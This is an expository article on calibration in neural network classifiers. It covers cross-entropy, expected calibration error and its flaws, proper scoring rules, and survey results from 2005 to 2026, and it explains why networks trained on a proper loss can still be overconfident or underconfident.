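# Miscalibration in neural networks as a gap between training objective and learned behaviour

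## Confidence, calibration and the training objective

A neural network that classifies images assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list and picks the class with the highest one. That probability is the network's confidence. The network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. It is miscalibrated when confidence and accuracy differ, and overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

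*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical case of overconfidence. A network called WideResNet 32 had an average confidence of 87% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, but only 72% of its answers were right. The network comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which made overconfidence a standard topic in deep learning.

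The 15-point gap is odd, given how such networks learn. They are trained to minimise cross-entropy, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. The overconfidence must therefore come from something other than what the loss favours in expectation, somewhere between the designer's intention and the finished weights.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

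The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns a list of logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, works through an example in which a picture gets logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, so the answer is "chicken" with a confidence of 0.69. Adding the same constant to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Multiplying them all by the same positive number other than 1 keeps the answer but changes the confidence. Doubling them, for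 example, raises the confidence in "chicken" to 0.90. Two networks can therefore agree on every answer, and so have the same accuracy, while their confidence differs greatly.

The cross-entropy loss for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. If the picture shows a chicken, the loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If it shows a dog, the loss is $-\log 0.10 \approx 2.30$. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct label approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce very large losses.

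Why not train on the number of mistakes directly? A tiny change to the weights almost never changes which class comes out on top, so the error count stays flat and its derivative carries no information. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge are cheerfully blunt about the substitution that follows: "we pluck out of thin air a differentiable loss function". (Cross-entropy has a better pedigree than that, as the section on proper losses below explains.)

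Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. It computes the derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to every weight $w$ in the network, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. With softmax and cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the label, a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. For the chicken picture that is $(0.21, -0.31, 0.10)$. A step against this gradient raises the chicken logit and lowers the other two. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes far less computation than using the whole dataset.

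Practitioners split their data before training. The optimiser uses the training set to set the weights, and the test set measures performance at the end. The test set has to be kept separate because a network could simply memorise its training examples, as Hanada (2026) points out in *Deep Learning for Physicists*. Hanada also warns against using test results to choose between designs, since the choice would then fit the test set too; a separate validation set is used instead. For CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues used 45,000 training images, 5,000 validation images and 10,000 test images. The figures of 87% and 72% are for images not used to set the weights.

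### Measuring calibration

Write $\hat Y$ for the network's answer, $Y$ for the correct label and $\hat P$ for the confidence. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

Among a calibrated network's predictions with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ is correct. A finite test set cannot check this exactly, because confidence varies continuously and two predictions rarely have the same value. The usual remedy is to sort the predictions into bins, for example fifteen intervals of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. The points lie on the diagonal for a calibrated network and below it for an overconfident one. The diagram does not show how many predictions are in each bin, so a large gap may involve only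 a few images.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In a set of 100 predictions, 60 have a confidence of 0.95 and 51 of those are right, so their accuracy is 0.85 and the gap is 0.10. The other 40 have a confidence of 0.65 and 24 are right, so their accuracy is 0.60 and the gap is 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$. Average confidence is 0.83 and overall accuracy is 0.75, so in this case the difference between them is also 0.08.

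That agreement holds only because both groups err in the same direction. If 30 of the 40 were right instead of 24, that group would be underconfident, with an accuracy of 0.75 against a confidence of 0.65. Average confidence would then be 0.83 and overall accuracy 0.81, a difference of only 0.02, while the ECE would rise to $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.10$. The ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, and the two are equal when all miscalibrated bins err in the same direction. For WideResNet 32 on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues report an ECE of 15.0%, the same size as the gap between 87% and 72%.

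Calibration is a different property from accuracy, and a predictor can have either without the other. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) makes the general point that always predicting the average label is calibrated, as is predicting the true probability for each input, yet any reasonable loss distinguishes the two. Similarly, given 100 equally common classes, an image classifier that assigns 1% to each class for every image has a confidence of 1%, an accuracy of 1% and an ECE of zero. Calibration is also an average, so a medical model can be calibrated across all patients but badly miscalibrated for the few who share a particular history.

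Calibration lets people take a probability at face value. Gopalan and Hu give the example of someone who incurs a loss of 0.1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 for getting caught in the rain without one. The best rule is to take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated, this rule remains the best way to use it, even when the forecast is far from the best one possible. The rule can fail when the forecast is miscalibrated. If it rains on 15% of the days with a forecast of 5%, someone following the rule leaves the umbrella at home on those days and incurs an expected loss of 0.135 a day, compared with 0.085 for carrying it.

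### Weaknesses of ECE

Expected calibration error (ECE) is still the most common measure of calibration, as *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) notes, but it has well-known defects.

Some of ECE's problems come from the bins. In the altered example above, a single wide bin covering both groups would have given an ECE of 0.02 instead of 0.10, because the overconfident sixty and the underconfident forty would have partly cancelled. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) lists this concealment of opposite errors as a basic limit of binning, along with ordinary sampling error. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that binned estimates are also biased and sensitive to details of implementation. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports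 that two separate groups found that changing the number of bins could change which of two models appeared better calibrated. Some researchers now use the data to choose the number of bins. ECESweep, the procedure in the language-model paper mentioned earlier, keeps adding bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

The ECE has a second defect, which would remain even with unlimited data and no bins: a tiny change in the predictions can change it greatly. Błasiok and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common inputs, $a$ and $b$, where the label of $a$ is always 0 and the label of $b$ is always 1. A predictor that gives label 1 a probability of ½ for both inputs is perfectly calibrated, since half the labels are 1. If the prediction for $a$ falls to 0.49 and the prediction for $b$ rises to 0.51, the inputs no longer share a prediction. Calibration then has to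 hold for each input separately, and the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.49. Binning does not fix this, because the result then depends on the number of bins. With an odd number of equal bins, both predictions fall into the middle bin and the measured error is 0. With an even number, a bin boundary separates them and the measured error is 0.49.

For problems with many classes, the usual version of ECE also measures calibration only for the top class. A diagnostic model that puts 70% on the most likely disease and is right 70% of the time would have an ECE of zero, even if it distributed the remaining 30% misleadingly among the alternatives.

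Smooth calibration error repairs the discontinuity. For a binary problem with predictor $f$ and label $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f) = \sup_{\eta} \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - f(x))\,\eta(f(x))\bigr],$$

where $\eta$ ranges over functions with values between −1 and 1 whose slope never exceeds 1. The same formula without the limit on slope gives back the ECE: set $\eta$ to +1 wherever the labels exceed the predictions on average and to −1 wherever they fall short, and every gap counts at its full size. In the two-input world that requires $\eta$ to leap from −1 to +1 between 0.49 and 0.51. A function with slope at most 1 can change by only 0.02 over that distance, and the smooth calibration error comes to about 0.005. Gopalan and Hu prove the general statement: if the predictions move by $d$ on average, the smooth calibration error moves by at most $2d$.

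A small smooth calibration error also implies that the predictor is close to some perfectly calibrated one, though the guarantee is loose. Błasiok and colleagues define the true distance from calibration, dCE, as the average change in predictions needed to reach the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) gives the relation in the form

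$$\mathrm{smCE} \le \mathrm{dCE} \le 4\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{smCE}}.$$

A smooth calibration error of 0.005 guarantees only that the distance from calibration is below 0.4. Błasiok and colleagues also prove that, constants aside, no measure that uses only predictions and labels can avoid a square-root relation of this kind. Smooth calibration does not extend easily to many classes, and Gopalan and Hu know of no measure with every desirable property. A related measure, SmoothECE, replaces the bins with a smoothing kernel, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses it for language models. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) distinguishes two measures called "smooth ECE" from each other and from smooth calibration error.

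These defects probably don't undermine measurements on real networks by much, at least for image classifiers. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024) built a continuous version of ECE by adding noise to the logits before measuring. They compared it with ordinary binned ECE for a range of models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and the two gave nearly identical results. A slight change to the predictions would not erase an ECE of 15% on CIFAR-100, but differences of a percentage point between two models are less reliable.

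### Proper losses

A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability, and strictly proper if no other prediction does equally well. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who wanted a way of scoring weather forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. In 1950 he proposed the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The logarithmic score, which is equivalent to cross-entropy, followed in 1952, and John McCarthy stated the general concept in 1956.

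A few lines of calculus show that cross-entropy is strictly proper. Suppose an input has label 1 with true probability $q$, strictly between 0 and 1, and the network predicts $p$. The loss is $-\log p$ with probability $q$ and $-\log(1-p)$ otherwise, so the expected loss is

$$L(p) = -q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p).$$

Its derivative is

$$L'(p) = -\frac{q}{p} + \frac{1-q}{1-p} = \frac{p - q}{p(1-p)}.$$

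The denominator is always positive, so the derivative is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when $p$ is above it. The expected loss is therefore lowest at $p = q$. With more than two classes, the expected loss equals the entropy of the true distribution, which the network cannot affect, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the predicted one. This divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

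Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a blurry photo that is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt. The expected loss is 0.673 for a model that predicts "shirt" with probability 0.6, but it rises to 0.984 at 0.9 and 1.848 at 0.99, so the loss penalises overconfidence heavily on average.

Some plausible losses do not behave this way. For the same photo, the expected absolute difference between the label and the prediction is $0.6(1-p) + 0.4p = 0.6 - 0.2p$, which is lowest at $p = 1$. If a network trained on this loss were overconfident, the loss itself would explain why.

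A predictor that can output any value for any input minimises expected cross-entropy by always outputting the true probability, because that is the best prediction for each input taken separately. This predictor is calibrated, and it makes as few errors as any classifier can because it always picks the most likely class. Real networks do not have this freedom, and *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that minimising a proper loss over a restricted family of predictors does not guarantee a calibrated one.

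### Three meanings of "the objective"

People who say that a network's behaviour departs from its objective may have any of three things in mind.

The designer of a classifier usually wants it to make few mistakes on new images and to give probabilities that a user can act on. In the first post on DeepMind's safety research blog, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini call the designer's wishes the "ideal specification" and, as Analytics India Magazine reports, distinguish them from the "design specification". The ideal specification need not have a formula.

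There is the population loss, the average cross-entropy over the whole distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that the data come from:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[-\log \hat p_y(x)\bigr]$$

The results about proper losses concern the expected loss over the whole data distribution. That distribution is unknown, so the expected loss can't be computed, but the loss on a held-out test set estimates it.

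And there is the training loss, the average over the $n$ examples in the training set:

$$\hat R_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log \hat p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

The optimiser computes only this one of the three. For a predictor fixed in advance, the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the population loss. But training uses the same $n$ examples to choose the predictor, which makes the estimate biased.

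The blurry photo shows how far the training loss and the population loss can differ. Suppose it appears once in the training set, labelled "shirt". It contributes $-\log p$ to the training loss, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to "shirt", and this contribution is lowest at $p = 1$. The single label does not record the 40% chance of a T-shirt. That chance could influence the network only through similar photos labelled "T-shirt", and only as far as the network has to treat similar photos alike. A network flexible enough to handle each training photo separately can push the training loss towards zero by approaching certainty on all of them, even though the blurry photo's contribution to the population loss is lowest at $p = 0.6$.

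Waghmare and Ziegel make the same distinction in statistical terms. Only the true distribution minimises a strictly proper loss over the population, but with finite samples different proper losses give different estimates. The population loss therefore favours calibrated probabilities, but the training loss may not, even though both use the same formula. For WideResNet 32, the designer wants calibrated confidence and the population loss favours it too, so it makes sense to look for the cause of the 15-point gap in the step from population to sample, the limits of what the network can represent, and the path that SGD takes through the weights.

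The gap is non-agentic in the sense that one can explain it without ascribing goals, search or intent to the network. WideResNet 32 maps an array of pixels to 100 logits by a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. It does not compare possible outputs by their consequences or keep anything in memory from one image to the next. SGD does perform a search, but it does so from outside the network during training, and the search is over by the time anyone measures calibration.

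The older theory of scoring rules centres on a forecaster who privately believes that the chance of rain is $q$ but may announce a different number if that lowers the expected penalty. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive. Overconfidence in an image classifier is different because the classifier has no private estimate of 72% that it reports as 87%. Its weights, as set by SGD, compute the 87% directly.

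## How well calibrated networks have been, from 2005 to 2026

WideResNet 32 doesn't represent networks from every period. Researchers found neural networks well calibrated in 2005, overconfident in 2017, well calibrated again in 2021 and, in some recent cases, underconfident. Cross-entropy was the usual loss for most of that time, so these changes help narrow down the cause of the gap between training objective and learned behaviour.

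### Historical measurements, 2005 to 2021

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, compared ten kinds of learning algorithm on eight problems with yes-or-no answers, such as telling the letter O from the rest of the alphabet. They trained every model on 4,000 cases and tested it on between 4,366 and 35,222 others. The neural networks' reliability diagrams followed the diagonal closely, and correcting their probabilities afterwards seemed to help on only one of the eight problems, and only a little. By contrast, boosted decision trees gave probabilities that were too far from 0 and 1, while naive Bayes, which treats the input features as independent, gave probabilities that were too close to 0 and 1.

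The diagrams somewhat overstate how well calibrated the networks were, because for each problem Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana plotted the best-calibrated model out of many sizes and settings. In a separate comparison, they chose models by performance on 1,000 held-out cases. Correction still made the neural networks worse, so their probabilities were probably already well calibrated.

In 2017, Guo and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-100. LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%. A residual network (ResNet) with 110 layers was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53%. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes instead of 100: LeNet had an ECE of 3.02% and the ResNet 4.60%. Most of the networks they tested on images and text had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

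Two networks had an ECE below 1%. One read house numbers (0.44%) and the other sorted Reuters news articles (0.85%). Both tasks were easy, with error rates of about 2% and 3%. Confidence can't go above 100%, so a network that is overconfident in every bin can't have an ECE larger than its error rate. The ECE of these two networks was about a quarter of that maximum, compared with about half for WideResNet 32 on CIFAR-100.

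To find out what had changed since LeNet, Guo and colleagues varied the network and its training one feature at a time. The ECE on CIFAR-100 grew substantially when they made a ResNet deeper with 64 filters in each layer, and also when they made it wider at a fixed depth of 14 layers. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to speed up training, raised the ECE of a six-layer network at both high and low learning rates, while slightly improving its accuracy. By 2017 practitioners were using much less weight decay, a penalty on large weights, than before. When Guo and colleagues increased it in a 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

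They did not claim to have shown causes, but their results suggest that closer fitting to the training labels may have contributed to miscalibration. Changes that let a network fit those labels more closely tended to raise the ECE, and a penalty that limited the fit lowered it.

Their most telling observation comes from a single training run, again with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), they cut the learning rate to a tenth, and both test error and test cross-entropy immediately dropped. Test error then fell further, from 29% to 27%, while test cross-entropy rose. Test cross-entropy estimates the population loss, which favours true probabilities, so by that measure the network was getting worse even as it picked the right class more often. Choosing the final weights by accuracy would have selected an overconfident network.

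*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found no general trend for calibration to get worse as accuracy improved, although many researchers had seen one in results like those above. Several recent families were both more accurate on ImageNet and better calibrated than the networks from 2017. Among the best were MLP-Mixer and the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Unlike LeNet and ResNet, neither relies on convolution, which slides small filters across an image.

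Within most model families, the larger models made fewer errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs but had a somewhat higher ECE. On photographs with added blur, noise or other damage, the larger models in most families were better calibrated than the smaller ones.

Pretraining, meaning training on another dataset before the one of interest, had surprisingly little effect on calibration. Minderer and colleagues pretrained BiT, a type of ResNet, on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After a one-number correction for average over- or underconfidence, the ECE of one BiT model was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% respectively. Longer pretraining, however, made the models more accurate and less well calibrated. Because neither model size nor pretraining explained the differences between families, Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture did.

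That argument works by elimination, and the model families it compares differed in many ways at once. In addition, the number of bins determined whether the ECE of the corrected BiT models rose or fell as the error rate increased, because small bins inflate ECE more for less accurate models.

### The calibration generalisation gap

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, offered a way to reconcile these results. They measured the ECE on the training images as well as on new ones, and split the test ECE accordingly:

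$$\text{TestECE} \;\le\; \text{TrainECE} + \bigl|\text{TestECE} - \text{TrainECE}\bigr|$$

The last term is the calibration generalisation gap. The inequality holds for any two numbers, so the substance lies in two claims about networks trained with cross-entropy:

1. The training ECE is close to zero.
2. The calibration generalisation gap is no larger than the ordinary generalisation gap, which is the difference between the error rates on test and training data.

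If both hold, a network that makes about as many mistakes on new images as on its training images must be well calibrated on the new ones, whatever its architecture.

Carrell and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-5m, a synthetic dataset large enough to train a network without repeating images. It has five million training images and a million test images, which a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 produced and a second network labelled. The main experiments used only the cars and trucks. A small vision transformer was trained for 100 passes, with either the same 10,000 images in every pass or 10,000 new ones each time, a million in all. They used neither pretraining nor data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the training images).

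For roughly the first thousand batches, the network with reused images was well calibrated. Its ECE was below 5% on both training and test images, although it still got more than 20% of the test images wrong. Then it began to fit the particular 10,000 images it was trained on. The training error and training ECE fell toward zero, while the test ECE rose until it was close to the test error. The test error kept falling for a time after the test ECE began to rise, much as in the 2017 training run. By the end, most of the network's predictions were in the highest confidence bin.

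The network trained on fresh images kept its test ECE at or below about 5%. Both conditions used the same architecture, loss and number of images processed, so the reuse of images is the obvious explanation for the overconfidence. Theory supports this explanation, because when every batch is new, each gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population loss, and SGD in effect descends that loss, which favours true probabilities. When the images repeat, SGD instead descends the training loss for those images.

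The experiment is also evidence that architecture alone does not explain how well calibrated a network is. Vision transformers were among the best-calibrated families on ImageNet in 2021, but training one repeatedly on the same 10,000 images made it badly overconfident.

Carrell and colleagues repeated the test with ResNets, DenseNets, AlexNet, MLP-Mixers and plain convolutional networks. The second claim held for all of them throughout training, and again with ten classes and 25,000 images. When they trained eight networks on sets of 500 to 10,000 images, the final test ECE rose almost linearly with test error.

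Both claims are empirical regularities, which Carrell and colleagues state informally and expect to have exceptions. The second would fail for a predictor that is right 90% of the time on both training and test images, but is 90% confident on training images and 100% confident on test images. Its ordinary generalisation gap would be zero, but its calibration gap would be 10 points.

At the end of training, however, the second claim follows almost entirely from arithmetic. A network that has fitted every training label with near certainty has a training error and a training ECE of about zero. The claim then requires only that the test ECE not exceed the test error, which is true of any network that is overconfident in every bin. The claim is more informative earlier in training and for networks that never fit all their labels.

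It is also only an upper bound. WideResNet 32 had an error rate of 28% on new images and an ECE of 15%, so even if it had fitted its training set perfectly, the bound would have been nearly twice its ECE. If a deep and a shallow network both fit every training label, the one with fewer test errors has the lower bound but may well have the higher ECE. The bound alone therefore does not explain how high confidence rises within that limit.

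*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) proves a bound on the calibration gap, the expected difference between training and test ECE. The bound uses an information measure of, roughly, how much a network's outputs reveal about which examples it trained on. The theorem doesn't establish that training ECE is small or that the error rates bound the gap.

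Carrell and colleagues found a training ECE near zero throughout training, but Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, saw it rise and then fall in a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on CIFAR-10. The rise and fall appeared with several optimisers and learning rates, so only the low value late in training looks general. With Muon, a recent optimiser, the training ECE dropped almost to zero while the test ECE stayed high, so good calibration on training images is poor evidence of good calibration on new ones.

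This explanation reduces the conflict between the older measurements. A 110-layer ResNet can fit CIFAR-100 almost perfectly and still get many new images wrong, while LeNet presumably lacks the capacity to memorise so much. Weight decay narrows the gap between training and test error even when it is too strong for the best accuracy, which would explain why calibration kept improving as weight decay increased beyond that point. Nobody seems to have measured the training ECE of the 2005 networks, so the explanation is plausible but untested for them.

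### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Some newer image models are underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this on ImageNet in three recent designs (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA), which it compared with three older ones. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly and had an ECE of 9.4%, so its average confidence was probably around 77%. A vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had an ECE of 3.8%.

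Memorising the training labels would not produce this, because it raises confidence. Hekler and colleagues name the architecture, the pretraining data, and techniques such as data augmentation and regularisation as possible causes, but they did not separate their effects. Many of these techniques alter the images or the loss during training, so a model that uses them is not trained purely with cross-entropy on the original labels.

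An ECE of 5% or 6% on ImageNet is still common. *TreemapMix* (2026) reports values from 5.2% to 6.3% for four compact vision transformers trained for 110 epochs with standard augmentation. The two ImageNet networks that Guo and colleagues measured in 2017 had similar ECEs, 5.48% and 6.28%. However, ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the older and newer networks may have erred in different directions.

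All these measurements used test images much like the training images. Calibration can change drastically when the images differ, for example because a camera is dirty, a hospital has bought a new scanner or clouds block a satellite's view. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) tested networks on ordinary photographs and on versions with the heaviest grade of blur, noise and similar damage. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud added. The encoders' weights were kept fixed, and a simple classifier was trained on top of each.

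| Network | Changed images | ECE on ordinary images | ECE on changed images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet 28-10 | CIFAR-100, heaviest damage | 6.3% | 28.8% | Ziomek and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, heaviest damage | 5.8% | 2.8% | Ziomek and colleagues |
| Encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images | Simulated cloud, grade 3 | 2.3% | 44% | Lehmann and colleagues |
| Encoders pretrained on general photographs | Simulated cloud, grade 3 | 2.4% | 25% | Lehmann and colleagues |

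The vision transformer in the second row seems to have become better calibrated on badly damaged photographs. The results of Hekler and colleagues suggest that this is because a change in the data usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which makes an overconfident network worse but moves an underconfident one towards calibration. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, the ECE of their three recent models fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of the three older ones rose by 1.6 to 5.1. If the transformer in the table started out underconfident, its 2.8% comes from a rise in relative confidence that happened to offset the underconfidence.

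Hekler and colleagues also tested a ViT-B/16, and its ECE rose as the damage got worse. ECE therefore changed in opposite directions for two networks with the same architecture, most likely because they were trained differently.

In the satellite experiment, the two groups of encoders were indistinguishable on clear images, but the group with specialised pretraining did worse under cloud. Their internal representations of an image changed less when cloud covered it, although they lost just as much of the information needed for the task. At the highest cloud setting, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the classifiers were still so confident that a rule to set aside low-confidence predictions would have kept nearly all predictions.

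Recent evidence on architecture is mixed. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) used a calibration measure without bins on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and varied their brightness by up to 50% in either direction. A vision transformer stayed better calibrated than a ResNet throughout, in agreement with Minderer and colleagues. Hekler and colleagues found the opposite on medical images. They adapted four pretrained networks to ultrasound images, chest X-rays, retinal scans and photographs of skin, in datasets of 780 to about 109,000 images. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets, so a ranking from ImageNet is a poor guide to other kinds of image.

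Pretraining looks more useful than it did in 2021. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports on 420 models trained on eight tasks in which the test data changed in realistic ways, such as mammograms from a different scanner or wildlife photographs from new places. Models that started from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and changed data, and a further check ruled out their larger size as the reason. Minderer and colleagues had compared different amounts of pretraining, whereas this study compared pretraining with none. The pretrained models were also more accurate, as one would expect if the ordinary generalisation gap matters for calibration, because a network that already has useful features benefits less from memorising a small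 set of labelled images.

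## What minimising a proper loss does and does not guarantee

Many practitioners expect a model trained on a proper loss to be calibrated. According to an earlier version of *Probability calibration* in the scikit-learn user guide, logistic regression "returns well calibrated predictions by default as it directly optimizes Log loss" (also called cross-entropy). The reasoning is that the true probabilities are calibrated and have the lowest expected loss, so a model that minimises the loss should be calibrated too.

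The current scikit-learn guide is more careful, calling logistic regression only "more likely" to be calibrated, and its example uses data whose true probabilities have the form the model assumes. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) still says that strictly proper losses push models towards calibrated probabilities, but adds that cross-entropy falls far short of its theoretical guarantee when data are scarce. The best model in a family can also be miscalibrated even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser.

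### A counterexample with unlimited data

Błasiok and colleagues give a simple case in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* Each input is a single number $x$, and the labels 0 and 1 are equally common. Inputs with label 0 are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and inputs with label 1 are spread evenly between −1 and 3. Any input below −1 has label 0, and any input above 1 has label 1. Between −1 and 1 the two classes are equally dense, so the true probability of label 1 is ½.

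Logistic regression, which amounts to a neural network with no hidden layers, predicts label 1 with probability

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ax+b)}},$$

and training sets only the slope $a$ and the intercept $b$. The best intercept is 0 by symmetry. Setting the derivative of the expected cross-entropy with respect to $a$ to zero gives

$$\int_{-1}^{3} \frac{x}{1+e^{ax}}\,dx = 0,$$

and the numerical solution is $a \approx 1.45$.

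| Input $x$ | True probability of label 1 | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Each prediction comes from exactly one value of $x$, so we can read the table as a reliability diagram. When the model predicts 0.79, the label is 1 only half the time. The model is overconfident where the classes overlap and underconfident elsewhere. Its accuracy is 75% and its average confidence is about 80%. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the predicted probabilities is about 0.12.

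More data would not help, because the calculation already uses the whole distribution. The true probability is a step function with two steps, while logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. If the two classes had normal distributions with the same variance, the true probability would be exactly such a curve, and logistic regression would recover it. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a more general case. Normal distributions with the same means and variances as the two classes here would give a slope of 1.5. The fitted slope of 1.45 is close to that, so the model's predictions are nearly those that would be correct for normally distributed classes.

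The family also contains a perfectly calibrated predictor. With $a = b = 0$ the model predicts ½ for every input, and half the labels are 1. But its expected cross-entropy is 0.693, against 0.424 for the miscalibrated model, so minimising the loss does not select it. Gopalan and Hu explain that, in general, minimising a proper loss over a family finds the member closest to the true probabilities, with closeness defined by the loss. The closest member need not be calibrated.

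The minimum does guarantee something. At the best $a$ and $b$ both derivatives of the expected loss are zero, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x) - y] = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[x\,(f(x) - y)\bigr] = 0.$$

The first equation is what scikit-learn calls the balance property, meaning that the average prediction equals the average label (here both are ½). Calibration is a much stronger condition, because the errors must average to zero separately at every value of the prediction. A model with only two adjustable parameters cannot guarantee this.

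### Relabelling the outputs

We can easily repair the model in the counterexample without looking at $x$ again. If we replace every output below 0.19 with 0, every output above 0.81 with 1, and everything in between with 0.5, the outputs equal the true probabilities and the expected loss falls from 0.424 to 0.347. The remaining loss is unavoidable and comes from the half of the inputs whose labels are equally likely to be 0 or 1.

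Błasiok and colleagues prove that an improvement of this kind is available exactly when a predictor is miscalibrated. Let $\kappa$ be any function that takes an output $v$ and replaces it with another probability $\kappa(v)$. For a strictly proper loss $\ell$, a predictor $f$ is perfectly calibrated if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x))] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))] \quad\text{for every } \kappa.$$

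We can prove this one output value at a time. Suppose $f$ is calibrated, and take all the inputs for which it outputs 0.7. Of these inputs, 70% have label 1, so the average of a proper loss over the group is lowest at a prediction of 0.7. Changing the output for the whole group therefore can't lower the average loss, and the same holds for every other output value.

Suppose $f$ is not calibrated, and only 60% of the inputs with output 0.7 have label 1. Changing 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the expected loss on that group, because the loss is strictly proper. In general, relabelling each output $v$ as $\mathbb{E}[y \mid f(x) = v]$ never raises the expected loss at any output, and lowers it wherever the two values differ. Foster and Vohra proved an equivalent result for squared loss in 1998, using relabellings that change only one output value.

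This is a weak kind of optimality. A relabelling cannot separate two inputs that share an output, so in the counterexample the predictor that always outputs ½ passes the test, even though its loss is far from the lowest possible. This optimality also differs from the usual condition of a zero gradient. The best logistic regression has a zero gradient in both $a$ and $b$, yet a relabelling lowers its loss, because no choice of $a$ and $b$ produces the staircase.

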